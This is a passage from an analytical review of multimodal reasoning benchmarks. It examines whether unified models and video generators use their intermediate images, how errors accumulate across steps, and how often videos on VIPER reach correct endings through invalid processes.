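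Liang and colleagues go further and call cross-modal reasoning the fundamental driver of image quality on these tasks. Their main evidence is that open models score lower than proprietary ones on reasoning, alignment and images. (Their figure of about 38% for the reasoning gap is how much higher the proprietary models score, which makes the open models 28% lower.) But the proprietary models may just be better at both reasoning and drawing. BAGEL's improvement is stronger evidence that reasoning helps, and it also shows where reasoning doesn't help.

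### A plan without extra drawings

*RealUnify* (Shi, Dong and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the missing test of a plan followed by a single drawing. Of its 1,000 tasks, 600 require the model to work something out before drawing an image. For example, the prompt may contain a short program whose output describes the picture, or a calculation that determines what the picture should show.

Each model does the tasks twice. In the direct run, it draws from the original prompt. In the stepwise run, it first rewrites the prompt as a simple, explicit instruction, then draws one image from that instruction. In one case, BAGEL worked out in text that the object described was a lightsaber and then drew one. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges each image by answering a list of yes-or-no questions about it.

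Working in steps gives the model no outside knowledge. If it does better that way, it could work out what to draw, but when drawing directly it either did not do so or did not use the answer. The difference therefore estimates how much the model loses between understanding and drawing. The estimate may be slightly too high, because a shorter, clearer prompt could improve the drawing even when the task needs no reasoning.

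Shi and colleagues also paired two separate models. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the instruction, and GPT-Image-1 drew an image from it. All scores are percentages of tasks.

| Type of task | BAGEL, direct | BAGEL, stepwise | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then GPT-Image-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 46 | 74 | 93 |
| Common sense | 70 | 80 | 86 |
| Mathematics | 23 | 26 | 43 |
| Logic | 29 | 37 | 70 |
| Science | 21 | 29 | 53 |
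| Code | 7 | 40 | 91 |
| Average | 32.7 | 47.7 | 72.7 |

BAGEL gained most on code and world knowledge, where a few words can state the answer once the model has worked it out. It gained only 3 points on mathematics. Even the pair of specialists drew fewer than half of the mathematical images correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro could probably do most of the calculations, so many of these failures are likely drawing errors. Shi and colleagues list wrong object counts among the common faults of image generation.

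All eleven open models did better on average when they wrote their own instructions before drawing, but BAGEL's gain of 15 points was exceptional. Ovis-U1 gained 8.1 points, the median gain was 2.6, and two models gained just 0.2. Shi and colleagues take the gains as a sign that the models have the necessary knowledge but don't use it when drawing. This fits BAGEL well, but most of the other models still failed at least 60% of the tasks after writing their own instructions, so unused knowledge was a small part of their problem.

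### When the intermediate step is an image

Both benchmarks also test the opposite order, in which a model draws first and then answers a question in text, but the results are less encouraging.

In RealUnify's 400 tasks of this kind, the model chooses one of four options. In the stepwise run, it first edits the picture by reordering shuffled pieces, recolouring parts of a figure, highlighting a relevant region or marking a path. All eight models that could edit images scored lower on average with this editing step than without it. BAGEL fell from 39.3% to 35.8% and Ovis-U1 from 39.0% to 29.5%.

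The losses varied by task. Restoring shuffled pictures helped six of the eight models, and OmniGen2 rose from 30% to 42%. Highlighting lowered scores the most, with Ovis-U1 falling from 60% to 31%. The highlighting questions often concern small details in large photographs, and an image model that redraws a photograph to highlight a region can easily lose those details. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 73% of these questions correctly on its own but only 21% from images edited by GPT-Image-1, which is no better than guessing.

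Shi and colleagues say the drop suggests that models rely on their understanding in the direct run and neglect generation. A simpler explanation is that the edited images were poor and the models were right to answer without them. In two published examples, BAGEL failed with its own intermediate step and succeeded with a correct one. Similarly, GPT-4.1 did better with supplied images in *Uni-MMMU*.

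ROVER's 404 text-answer tasks show small gains instead. They cover robot actions and physical events, logic and geometry, and visual puzzles such as jigsaws. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with text alone, then with generated images as well.

| Model | Physical world | Logic and mathematics | Visual perception | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 36.9 → 40.6 | 42.0 → 44.9 | 43.7 → 50.0 | 40.8 → 43.6 |
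| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.2 → 35.6 | 32.6 → 30.4 | 39.8 → 43.0 | 35.2 → 36.3 |
| BAGEL with written reasoning | 24.9 → 26.6 | 23.1 → 24.6 | 32.2 → 34.1 | 26.7 → 28.4 |
| UniCoT | 24.6 → 26.7 | 21.7 → 21.7 | 33.5 → 34.1 | 26.7 → 27.5 |

Nano Banana's overall gain of 2.8 points amounts to about 11 tasks, and UniCoT's gain amounts to about three tasks. The gains roughly follow the quality of the intermediate images. The judge gave Nano Banana's images 66.5 out of 100 in visual perception, where they helped most, and 14.8 in logic and mathematics, where they helped least.

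Liang and colleagues write that flawed visual reasoning is worse than none. In the table, only Gemini 2.0 Flash's logic score supports this, and Nano Banana improved slightly despite its very poor diagrams. Liang and colleagues also passed generated images to a separate vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its accuracy rose by 3.5 points on the physical tasks and 3.8 on perception, and fell by 1.4 on logic. These changes are consistent with their claim but too small to settle it.

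### How errors accumulate

When drawing errors are independent, a long sequence is less likely to be flawless, but its last image is as likely to be right as its first. If errors carry over into later images, accuracy falls from one step to the next. Researchers have to score each step individually to see whether this happens.

*WorldCast* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 195 four-step tasks from its full benchmark of 320. Each task asks for a series of images showing how a scene changes. In one, a robot moves four oranges from a drawer into bowls, one orange per image. A judge model marks each image right or wrong according to what that step requires, with instructions not to mark an image down because another step failed.

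| System | Accuracy at step 1 (%) | Accuracy at step 4 (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseNova-U1 | 42.6 | 27.2 | −15.4 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 67.7 | 48.7 | −19.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro guided by GPT-6 Astra | 82.6 | 76.4 | −6.2 |

GPT-Image-2.5, which OpenAI pairs with its language model GPT-6 Astra, stayed relatively stable across the four steps.

Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the decline, even if later steps are harder, for example because there are more objects to track. All the systems had the same tasks, and a better language model removed two thirds of Nano Banana Pro's decline. Yan and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing amount of text and images a system must take into account. Faults in earlier images are another likely cause, since those images feed into the next step. Replacing each generated image with a correct one before the model continued would show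 how much of the decline comes from the model's own mistakes.

When the language model GPT-6 Astra controls the process, it writes a prompt for each image and selects which earlier images to supply as references. Nano Banana Pro generates the image, which GPT-6 Astra then receives as input before writing the next prompt. GPT-6 Astra can't have an image redrawn, but it can adapt the next prompt to what the image shows.

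This guidance raised accuracy by 14.9 points at the first step and 27.7 points at the last. More than half of the final improvement was therefore present in the first image, before errors could accumulate, and the rest came from accuracy declining more slowly across the steps. Most sequences probably still contained an error. If every step were 82.6% accurate and errors were independent, only 47% of four-step sequences would be entirely correct (0.826⁴).

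These results seem to conflict with ViGoR-Bench, where a planner made Nano Banana Pro worse. The main difference is that in WorldCast the model has to draw the whole series with or without GPT-6 Astra, so the guidance adds no extra drawings. GPT-6 Astra also responds to each image and is newer than either of ViGoR-Bench's planners.

Working in steps can be a large advantage for a system that handles it well. When Yan and colleagues had GPT-Image-2.5 draw all the states at once in a single grid image instead of step by step, its overall score fell from 72.8 to 50.1. On tasks with logical rules, such as pushing crates in a game, its score fell from 74.3 to 23.0. Nano Banana Pro lost only about two points overall.

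### Weak planning, weak drawing or a poor handover

WorldCast's overall scores can be used to compare the effects of changing the language model and the image model separately, which helps to distinguish planning from drawing. The scores don't isolate the final result, because they combine task completion, causal plausibility and visual consistency over the whole series.

Weak planning explains part of the failures. Nano Banana Pro's overall score rose from 42.8 to 61.2 when GPT-6 Astra guided it, though the image model stayed the same. The benefit seems to level off once the guiding language model is strong. The older GPT-Image-2 already worked with GPT-5.5, and its score improved only marginally when GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.5.

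The evidence that weak drawing limits the final result is at least as strong. With GPT-6 Astra guiding both image models, Nano Banana Pro scored 61.2 and GPT-Image-2.5 scored 72.8, so the choice of language model can't explain the 11.6-point gap. Part of the gap may come from how well the image models interpret GPT-6 Astra's prompts rather than how well they draw. Drawing also seems to be the main obstacle in RealUnify's mathematical tasks.

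Many of these errors can be repaired. Yan and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra inspect the images and redo the bad ones, using at most twice as many image calls as there were steps. Nano Banana Pro's score rose from 61.2 to 72.5, and GPT-Image-2.5's from 72.8 to 80.2. The image models could evidently draw many of the states they had missed, although GPT-6 Astra could also improve its prompts between attempts.

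The clearest evidence of a poor handover is BAGEL's 15-point gain in RealUnify, since the model received nothing except its own rewritten prompt. Most other models gained much less, so this explanation doesn't apply equally to all unified models. A poor handover could also explain ROVER's low alignment scores in logic and mathematics, but so could weak drawing.

The balance seems to depend on what the picture has to show. Writing the solution down first removes much of the difficulty when a few words can state it, as in the code and world-knowledge tasks. If the solution is an exact diagram, most of the difficulty is still in drawing it, even from a correct description. To measure the three causes, researchers would need to give each model both its own plan and a correct one, and have it draw from each plan in one image and in several. None of the four benchmarks does this on a single set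 of tasks.

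## Do models use the intermediate images they draw?

Whether models use their own drawings depends on the model and the task. In *Sketch, Don't Paint*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) deleted a model's drawings before it answered. Its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 24.2% on grid mazes, barely changed on four other benchmarks, and rose on a sixth.

Process scores can't show whether a model uses the images it draws, because they measure only the quality of the images. A model may draw a correct diagram and not use it, or draw a wrong one, ignore it and still answer correctly. ROVER's alignment score has the same limit, because text and an image can agree without either depending on the other.

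### Testing by intervention

To test whether a model's answer depends on the image it drew, researchers change only the image. They let the model write its text and draw, then remove, replace or corrupt the image and have the model continue to an answer. The table shows hypothetical results for a model that answers 100 maze questions.

| Image before the answer | Right answers | Newly wrong | Newly right |
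|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own drawing | 60 | – | – |
| No drawing | 58 | 10 | 8 |
| A drawing of a wrong route | 40 | 24 | 4 |

Removing the drawings reduces the number of correct answers by only two, so they are of little use overall. Corrupting them reduces it by 20, so the model does take information from them. A benchmark therefore needs both interventions to measure how useful the drawings are and how much the model depends on them. Although the net effect of removal is small, it changes the outcome on 18 questions. Some of those changes could be due to chance, which a second run with the original drawings would reveal.

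A null effect shows only that the intervention made no net difference to accuracy on these questions. The model may still be able to use images. The drawing may have repeated what was already visible in the problem, or the corruption may have missed the part that mattered. The model may also have detected the corruption and compensated for it.

Another possibility is that the answer was settled before the image appeared. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this for models that crop and enlarge parts of a picture instead of drawing. It subtracted the probability a model gave the strongest wrong option from the probability it gave the correct one, then compared this gap after the real crop and after a crop from elsewhere in the picture. For example, if the gap rises from 0.2 to 0.7 with the real crop but only to 0.3 with the irrelevant one, the content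 of the crop contributed 0.4.

For 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's crops, the gap was already above 0.95 before the crop, and these crops contributed almost nothing. The others contributed 0.55 on average. For another model, DeepEyes, the gap rose by 0.412 after real crops and by 0.359 after irrelevant ones, so most of the rise did not depend on what the crop showed.

A large drop in accuracy can also be misleading. When Wang and colleagues replaced every crop requested by the model Mini-o3, its accuracy on VStar, a set of questions about small details in large photographs, fell from 87.8% to 23.6%. But 84.8% of these runs reached the limit on crops, because the model often detected the mismatch and kept requesting new ones. Forcing the model to answer at the limit recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

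### Images that carry the solution, and images that don't

Lu and colleagues tested ThinkMorph, a version of BAGEL trained to reason with generated images. They varied only the drawing, keeping the same problem and the same text before it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on mazes, jigsaws and questions about visual details.

| Image before the answer | Mazes (VSP) | Jigsaws (BLINK) | Details (MMVP) |
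|---|---|---|---|
| Original drawing | 72.2 | 63.3 | 81.3 |
| New drawing from the same text | 71.2 | 64.7 | 81.0 |
| Rough version of the original drawing | 69.7 | 68.0 | 81.3 |
| No drawing | 24.2 | 65.3 | 81.0 |
| Blank grey image | 23.5 | 66.7 | 79.3 |
| Copy of the problem image | 27.3 | 64.7 | 82.3 |
| Random noise | 20.3 | 59.3 | 73.0 |

The maze drawings evidently contain the solution. Accuracy is about as low with the grey image or the copy as with no drawing, so ThinkMorph doesn't merely need some image in that position.

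Lu and colleagues call the jigsaw and detail drawings decorative. On 41% of the jigsaws and 28% of the detail questions, ThinkMorph stated its answer before drawing, and it kept that answer 98% of the time. Random noise still lowered its score on the detail questions by 8.3 points, so the model was processing the image even though its own drawings added nothing useful.

On VStar, removing the drawings raised accuracy from 58.1% to 64.9%. But on the same benchmark, drawings helped another model built on BAGEL, Bagel-Zebra-CoT, which scored 52.9% with them and 40.3% without.

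On mazes, the rough drawings made with 8 denoising steps worked almost as well as the finished ones made with 49. A process score that rewards polished images therefore partly measures something the model doesn't need for its reasoning.

### See2ThinkBench

Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *See2Think*, combine removal and corruption with scores for the process. Their benchmark, See2ThinkBench, has 1,200 problems from nine existing datasets, with 100 in each of 12 categories:

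- **2D structured problems:** geometry, spatial puzzles, physics, chemistry, general science and abstract patterns.
- **3D scenes:** object attributes, and questions that combine several objects and relations.
- **Real-world scenes:** robot manipulation, changes in a robot's surroundings, visual common sense and intuitive physics.

To filter out problems that don't require the picture, Yan and colleagues had one model describe each picture and another try to answer from the description alone. They dropped any problem that the second model got right in at least three of five attempts.

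The tested models send structured requests to an external renderer instead of generating images themselves. For example, a model can request a line between two points, giving coordinates and a label. It can also ask the renderer to highlight, annotate, trace, crop or enlarge something. The renderer receives only the current picture and the request, and returns the edited picture. The model then writes its next step and can request more changes before it answers. Its first step must include a request, even if the problem doesn't call for one.

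Each model attempts every problem under four conditions. In the first, it reasons in text about the original picture. In the second, it writes visual requests that are not carried out. In the third, it sees the rendered results. In the fourth, an image editor alters details that matter to the problem while keeping the picture natural-looking, and the model isn't told.

The last column below shows how often the answer differed between the third and fourth conditions. The other columns give accuracy, and all figures are percentages.

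| Model | Text only | Requests not rendered | Requests rendered | Corrupted | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 | 52.0 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 | 54.2 |

o3 did better when it received the pictures it requested than when it only requested them, while the other three models did worse. GPT-5.5 lost the most on geometry, where it scored 81% with text only, 60% when its requested pictures were not rendered and 46% when they were. More than half of that loss occurred before it received any new picture, so the procedure of requesting pictures itself seems to lower its score. It also scored higher with corrupted pictures (55%) than with ordinary ones.

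Corruption lowered every model's overall accuracy, but nearly all of the drop came from the 3D scenes. Accuracy there fell by an average of 13.6 points across the four models, compared with less than half a point in each of the other two groups. The models depended on the pictures in 3D scenes but didn't benefit from them, since average accuracy with ordinary renderings was about one point lower than with unrendered requests.

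The share of answers that changed was much larger than the drop in accuracy, partly because a wrong answer can change to another wrong one. Without a repeat of the ordinary condition, it's unclear how many of these changes the corruption caused. A model's output can vary a lot between runs even when its input stays the same. When Lu and colleagues had ThinkMorph redraw its mazes from the same text, it gave the same route only 61.2% of the time.

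The corruptions also varied in quality. Human reviewers examined 120 of them, and only 68 met all five quality criteria, such as changing relevant content and looking plausible. Accuracy on those 68 problems fell by 8.8 points. The main results may therefore understate how much the models depend on the pictures, although that drop is a net loss of only six correct answers.

### What the process scores add

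For the rendered condition, GPT-5.4 picks the most important visual step in each response and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1 on three criteria. Action relevance is whether the request targets evidence that matters. Render faithfulness is whether the returned picture carries out the request. Feedback uptake is whether the later reasoning uses what the picture shows.

| Model | Action relevance | Render faithfulness | Feedback uptake |
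|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.985 | 0.616 | 0.772 |
| o3 | 0.978 | 0.614 | 0.830 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.976 | 0.630 | 0.694 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.958 | 0.594 | 0.871 |

Faithful rendering has the lowest scores, and Yan and colleagues conclude that it is the clearest bottleneck. But a low score for a step doesn't show that the step limits the final result. Responses with right answers had somewhat more faithful pictures than those with wrong answers in 3D scenes (by 0.097), but less faithful pictures in real-world scenes (by 0.065).

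Compared with the unrendered condition, completely unfaithful pictures came with a net loss of 6.1 points on 2D problems and 9.3 points in 3D scenes. Fully faithful pictures made almost no difference in any group, with net changes between −1.2 and +0.9 points. A better renderer would probably prevent some harm without making the pictures much more useful.

Feedback uptake comes closest to measuring whether an answer depends on the images, but the judge infers it from the text, so the corruption test provides a check. In 3D scenes, corruption lowered accuracy by 3.5 points for responses with an uptake score of 0, 10.3 points for those with 0.5 and 15.5 points for those with 1. In the other two groups, the loss did not rise steadily with uptake. Qwen3-VL-32B had the highest uptake score of the four models but lost the least accuracy under corruption. Text that refers to a picture is therefore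 weak evidence, on its own, that the answer depends on the picture.

### Why results on generated images conflict

In *Can image generation help visual reasoning?*, Yu, Jing and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models write a short hint describing a helpful image. A generator drew the image, and the vision-language model then answered with both the original and the new image as input. Across 13 pairs of models and ten tasks, accuracy fell in 106 of 130 comparisons, by 3.7 points on average.

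Like the comparison in *UniG2U-Bench*, this one changes the procedure as well as the image. Yu and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test that kept the hint fixed, using Qwen3-VL-8B and the generator FLUX.1-Kontext. On VStar, the model scored 60.2% with the hint alone, 58.6% with a second copy of the original picture and 49.7% with the generated image. Compared with the hint alone, the generated image introduced 28 errors and corrected 8. On ChartQAPro, a set of 1,425 questions about charts, it introduced 28 errors and corrected 27, so the net effect was near zero even though 55 outcomes changed.

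For 43 of the VStar questions, the hint asked for an enlarged detail. The model got 30 right with no extra image, 31 with a real crop of the original and 22 with a generated enlargement. The generated images lowered accuracy, while the real crops barely changed it. Correct images did help on some other tasks, as they had in Uni-MMMU, with a gain of 5.1 points on mazes.

*Reasoning with Image Generation* (Singhi, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. Their system, REIMAGIN, lets a language model call an image generator at any point in its reasoning. It beat text-only reasoning on most of six visual tasks, with gains of up to 25%. Removing only the generator lowered performance on all six. This shows that the generator is useful, but it doesn't test whether each answer follows from a particular image.

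The two studies differ in who decides what to draw. Singhi and colleagues wrote examples showing the model a good strategy for each task, such as redrawing dashed lines as solid ones before tracing them. In Yu and colleagues' study, the models had to think of a useful image themselves, and 66% of the failures examined began with a bad hint. REIMAGIN's tasks also suit drawing better than VStar's, which involve searching for small details. Redrawing a photograph can spoil those details, as in RealUnify.

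### Modal isolation and how to train against it

Li and colleagues use the term modal isolation for a breakdown in both directions, in which images drift from the text and the text then ignores the images. Their example is the maze response described earlier. They define a loss for each change of modality:

Text-to-image loss = d(intended state, drawn state)

Image-to-text loss = d(drawn state, state the next text describes)

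Here d measures how much two states of the problem differ. In the maze both losses are large, because the path doesn't follow the planned moves and the text then misdescribes the path. The losses can also compound, since misreading one image leads to a worse instruction for the next.

Their training method, MoTiF, starts from BAGEL and treats the two directions separately. The first stage uses worked solutions in which they replaced an image with a wrong one. A language model wrote text to point out the error and then either request a new drawing or continue from what the image should have shown. BAGEL learns to imitate this text, but not to draw the wrong images.

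The second stage trains BAGEL's drawing. The model receives a correct partial solution that ends with a drawing instruction and generates several candidate images. A VLM judge rewards the images that are logically equivalent to the reference image, regardless of what final answer they would lead to. Reinforcement learning then makes such images more likely.

Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each of four puzzle types. The last two columns give the judge's scores for single transitions before and after the second stage.

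| Puzzle | BAGEL accuracy (%) | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | Image follows text | Text reads image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 16.7 | 43.7 | 50.0 | 56.0 → 60.8 | 52.8 → 51.2 |
| Maze | 10.1 | 67.1 | 70.6 | 80.0 → 88.0 | 64.0 → 65.3 |
| Changing objects in a scene | 45.3 | 87.7 | 90.7 | 49.3 → 58.7 | 82.7 → 81.3 |
| Tracking a bouncing ball | 29.3 | 70.3 | 72.7 | 73.3 → 76.0 | 62.7 → 60.0 |

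Average accuracy rose from 25.4% to 71.0%, and the first stage accounts for about 42 of those 46 points. But that stage also trained BAGEL on thousands of correctly solved puzzles of the same type. The results include no model trained on the same solutions without the wrong images, so it's unclear how much the practice at spotting errors contributed.

The second stage is a cleaner test because it rewarded only the drawings. Accuracy rose on all four puzzle types, although the model was slightly less accurate at interpreting the images in its text on three of them. This suggests that the answers depend on the images. The evidence is modest because the reported percentages are consistent with test sets of 75 to 126 puzzles, which would make each gain only two to eight puzzles.

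This kind of training also makes the corruption test harder to interpret. A model that has learned to detect a wrong image and continue from the intended state should lose little accuracy when researchers corrupt its images, even if it checks every one.

*ThinkMorph-SSL* offers further evidence that models need training to use intermediate images. Before training, BAGEL answered 47.4% of 500 spatial questions correctly with text alone and 41.2% when it had to draw. Replacing its drawings with correct ones raised the score only to 42.0%, a difference of four questions.

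After training, the model could choose whether to draw. It made eight attempts at each of 150 problems from MMSI, a test of spatial reasoning across several views. On problems it tried both with and without drawing, it was right in 31.3% of attempts with an image and 18.5% of those without. Attempts with seriously defective images were wrong 67.8% of the time, compared with 47.4% for the rest. Both results are consistent with the model using its images, but neither comes from an intervention. An attempt without an image may have gone wrong for other reasons, and harder problems could lead to both worse drawings and more wrong answers. Replacing the trained model's images with correct ones, as was done with the untrained BAGEL, would be a more direct test.

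## How often do video models reach the right ending by an invalid route?

On VIPER, a benchmark built to measure this, 50% to 77% of the videos that reached the goal also broke a rule of the task, depending on the model. The share also depends on how many frames the judge sees and what counts as breaking a rule.

Generated video is a good test because every frame is a visible intermediate state. A model that answers with text and images can skip drawing the difficult steps. A four-second video at 24 frames per second has 96 frames, and a grader can check any of them. The model usually starts from a supplied picture, so if the last frame shows a solved puzzle, the frames in between should show the steps that led there. An object can still vanish and reappear elsewhere, but a grader can see the jump by checking the right frames.

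A video can move smoothly and still show an invalid process. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* distinguishes coherence between neighbouring frames from consistency of the world they show. If a mouse glides through a maze wall, the frames are coherent because each differs only slightly from the last, but the world is inconsistent because the wall doesn't stop the mouse.

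### The pilot test

Li and colleagues began VIPER with a pilot on 50 tasks from existing benchmarks. They chose tasks where the process matters, such as solving mathematics problems and tracing a path. Google's Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2 each generated one video per task.

When Li and colleagues judged only the last frame, Veo 3.1 was right on 66% of the tasks (33 videos) and Sora 2 on 70% (35). When they judged the whole video, the scores fell to 30% (15) and 24% (12). If the whole-video judgment also required a correct ending, 55% of Veo 3.1's correct endings and 66% of Sora 2's were reached by an invalid process.

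The pilot shows that outcome-hacking can be very common, but because of how Li and colleagues chose the tasks, the pilot's rates don't apply to video tasks in general. The sample is also too small to show which model outcome-hacks more often. Sora 2 had the higher rate in the pilot, but Veo 3.1 did on the full benchmark.

### Process-outcome consistency

The full benchmark has 309 items in 16 tasks, grouped into six domains. Each item has a starting picture, a prompt, a list of process constraints and a reference, which may be a video, an image of the solved state or a written solution. GPT-5 judges frames taken at regular intervals from each video and makes two decisions:

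- **Outcome consistency:** at least one sampled frame meets the goal.
- **Process consistency:** every sampled frame obeys the constraints.

A video achieves process-outcome consistency (POC) only if it passes both the process check and the outcome check. The number after "@" is the sampling rate, so POC@1.0 uses one frame per second.

POC counts only videos that pass both tests, so subtracting it from the outcome score gives the outcome-hacking rate. Han and colleagues also score video processes and results separately in ViGoR-Bench, but their averages don't show how often both were right in the same video.

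The table shows POC@1.0 for the two models from the pilot, in percent.

| Domain | Tasks | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Moving a shape to a marked place; zooming into a picture and back out | 22.2 | 10.4 |
| Structural | Mazes, Sudoku, tic-tac-toe, checkmate in one move | 20.0 | 42.5 |
| Symbolic | Writing out solutions to mathematics, knowledge and picture problems | 13.3 | 58.3 |
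| Spatial | Rolling dice, turning block structures, reassembling pictures | 10.7 | 4.0 |
| Physics | Experiments; games with collisions | 14.7 | 9.4 |
| Planning | Handling objects; following a route on a map | 41.0 | 15.1 |
| Overall | | 20.3 | 23.3 |

Sora 2 has the highest overall score of the six models tested, mainly because it can write legible text. In the symbolic tasks, a model has to write a worked solution on a whiteboard within the video. Veo 3.1 managed this 13.3% of the time, and the other four models never did. Averaged over the other five domains, Alibaba's Wan 2.6 scores 22.3, Veo 3.1 scores 21.7 and Sora 2 scores 16.3.

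### The share of right endings with an invalid process

The next table gives the overall results at one frame per second, as percentages. The last column shows the share of successful outcomes that had an invalid process, calculated by dividing the outcome-hacking rate by the outcome score.

| Model | Goal reached | Goal reached by a valid process | Published hacking rate | Share of successes with an invalid process |
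|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 26.6 | 7.7 | 27.9 | 71 |
| Hunyuan 1.5 | 27.5 | 8.1 | 19.4 | 71 |
| Seedance 1.5 | 41.1 | 9.5 | 31.6 | 77 |
| Wan 2.6 | 42.6 | 18.6 | 24.0 | 56 |
| Veo 3.1 | 56.1 | 20.3 | 35.8 | 64 |
| Sora 2 | 47.0 | 23.3 | 23.7 | 50 |

For Veo 3.1 the share is 35.8 / 56.1, or 64%, and for Sora 2 it is 23.7 / 47.0, or 50%. These figures only approximate the share of videos, because the overall scores weight the six domains equally even though the domains have different numbers of items.

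The published rate for Wan 2.2, 27.9, must be wrong, because a model can't reach the goal by an invalid process more often than it reaches the goal at all. For the other five models, the published rate equals the difference between the model's two scores. That difference is 18.9 for Wan 2.2, and its share in the table is calculated from 18.9.

The hacking rate alone can make a weak model look good. Hunyuan 1.5 has the lowest hacking rate in the table only because it seldom reaches the goal. When it does reach the goal, its process is invalid 71% of the time, compared with 64% for Veo 3.1, which has the highest hacking rate.

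Li and colleagues say in their introduction that the best models reach about 30% POC, with a hacking rate of around 20%, but neither figure fits their table well. Their abstract gives about 20% POC, as does the abstract of the July 2026 conference version, retitled *Beyond the Last Frame* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026).

Generating several videos for each task raises the chance that one of them is valid. With eight attempts, Veo 3.1 produced at least one valid success on 43.2% of the benchmark's tasks and Sora 2 on 58.6%. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, Veo 3.1 would have reached about 84% (1 − 0.797⁸) and Sora 2 about 88%. Both fell far short, so their failures are concentrated on tasks they rarely or never solve. A user would also need a way to identify the valid video among the eight, and an imperfect judge has eight chances to accept an invalid one.

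### What counts as an invalid process

VIPER's hacking rate includes some videos that reached the goal by a valid route. A video passes the outcome test if any sampled frame satisfies it, but the process test covers the whole video, including anything that happens after the model solves the task.

Video models usually produce clips of a fixed length. A checkmate in one move may take only a second or two, and Li and colleagues observed that models often keep changing the picture afterwards. Suppose a model makes the correct move in the first two seconds and then slides another piece across the board. The video passes the outcome test but fails the process test, so it counts as outcome-hacking even though the route to checkmate was valid. Li and colleagues call this a stop failure. A judge could distinguish such cases by recording when the video first reaches the goal and checking the frames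 before and after that point separately.

Models also alter parts of the picture unrelated to the task, such as the background. Such a change breaks a constraint if the task requires everything else to stay the same, but unlike drawing a path through a wall, it may not help the model reach the goal. Li and colleagues give examples of these failures but don't count them, so it's unclear how much of the hacking rate comes from actual shortcuts.

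Some models may break rules because the prompt doesn't state them. Li and colleagues describe many of the constraints as implicit, although their example prompt for a maze does forbid crossing the walls. When they added the constraints to Veo 3.1's prompts, its POC rose from 20.3% to 22.7% overall. Most of the gain came from the structural tasks, where POC rose from 20.0% to 31.3%. On planning, it fell from 41.0% to 37.6%.

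Li and colleagues list temporal reasoning among the domains that benefited, but Veo 3.1 scored 22.2% there both times. Missing instructions can therefore explain only a small part of the failures. Even with the rules in its prompt, Veo 3.1 failed more than two thirds of the structural tasks, where rules matter most.

### How frame sampling changes the score

The judge receives only a sample of each video, and the sampling rate has a large effect on POC. Li and colleagues tested three rates. The last column again shows the share of successful outcomes with an invalid process, calculated from their scores.

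| Model | Frames per second | Goal reached (%) | Process valid (%) | Both (%) | Successes with an invalid process (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 0.5 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 28.2 | 54 |
| Veo 3.1 | 1 | 59.7 | 21.8 | 20.3 | 66 |
| Veo 3.1 | 2 | 58.9 | 16.5 | 15.4 | 74 |
| Sora 2 | 0.5 | 47.1 | 35.4 | 28.0 | 41 |
| Sora 2 | 1 | 51.8 | 31.0 | 23.3 | 55 |
| Sora 2 | 2 | 48.5 | 32.0 | 21.9 | 55 |

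The two models are almost tied when their videos are sampled at half a frame per second, but Sora 2 leads by 6.5 points when the same videos are sampled at two frames per second. A POC score is therefore hard to interpret without its sampling rate.

Every frame must pass the process test, so the test gets harder with more frames, partly because denser sampling catches brief violations. If an object is inside a wall for half a second, sampling at 0.5 frames per second, or once every two seconds, has a 25% chance of catching it. The chance is 50% at one frame per second and 100% at two.

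Judge errors can produce the same decline. Suppose a video is valid, but the judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each frame. The video passes 92% of the time if the judge checks four frames (0.98⁴), 85% with eight and 72% with 16. A wrong rejection rate of about 5% per frame would be enough to explain Veo 3.1's whole decline from 28.2% to 15.4%.

There is some evidence that Veo 3.1's videos did contain more brief violations than Sora 2's. Veo 3.1's score fell by 45% between the lowest and highest sampling rates, while Sora 2's fell by 22%. Wrongly rejected frames would have lowered both scores by the same proportion if the judge made these errors equally often for both models and their videos were about equally long.

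The outcome scores suggest that the judge also makes errors when scoring outcomes. A single frame that meets the goal is enough to pass, so if the denser sample contains all the frames from the sparser one, a perfect judge would never give it a lower score. But Veo 3.1's outcome score fell from 61.5% to 58.9% as the sampling rate rose, and Sora 2's rose to 51.8% and then fell to 48.5%. Sora 2's process score also rose by a point between one and two frames per second, when it should only have fallen or stayed the same. The judge may have been less accurate on longer series of frames, or given different verdicts on different runs. Small reversals could also occur if the denser sample left out some frames from the sparser one.

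The movements in the wrong direction are only one to three points, much smaller than Veo 3.1's decline in POC. However, the outcome scores at one frame per second are higher here than in the main results, by 3.6 points for Veo 3.1 and 4.8 points for Sora 2, although the POC scores are identical. Using the higher outcome scores would raise the share of successes with an invalid process from 64% to 66% for Veo 3.1 and from 50% to 55% for Sora 2. Differences of a few points between models are therefore weak evidence.

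When Veo 3.1 followed the rules throughout a video, it almost always reached the goal as well. At one frame per second, 21.8% of all its videos had a valid process, and 20.3% had a valid process and reached the goal. Only 1.5% had a valid process but did not reach the goal, compared with 7.7% for Sora 2.

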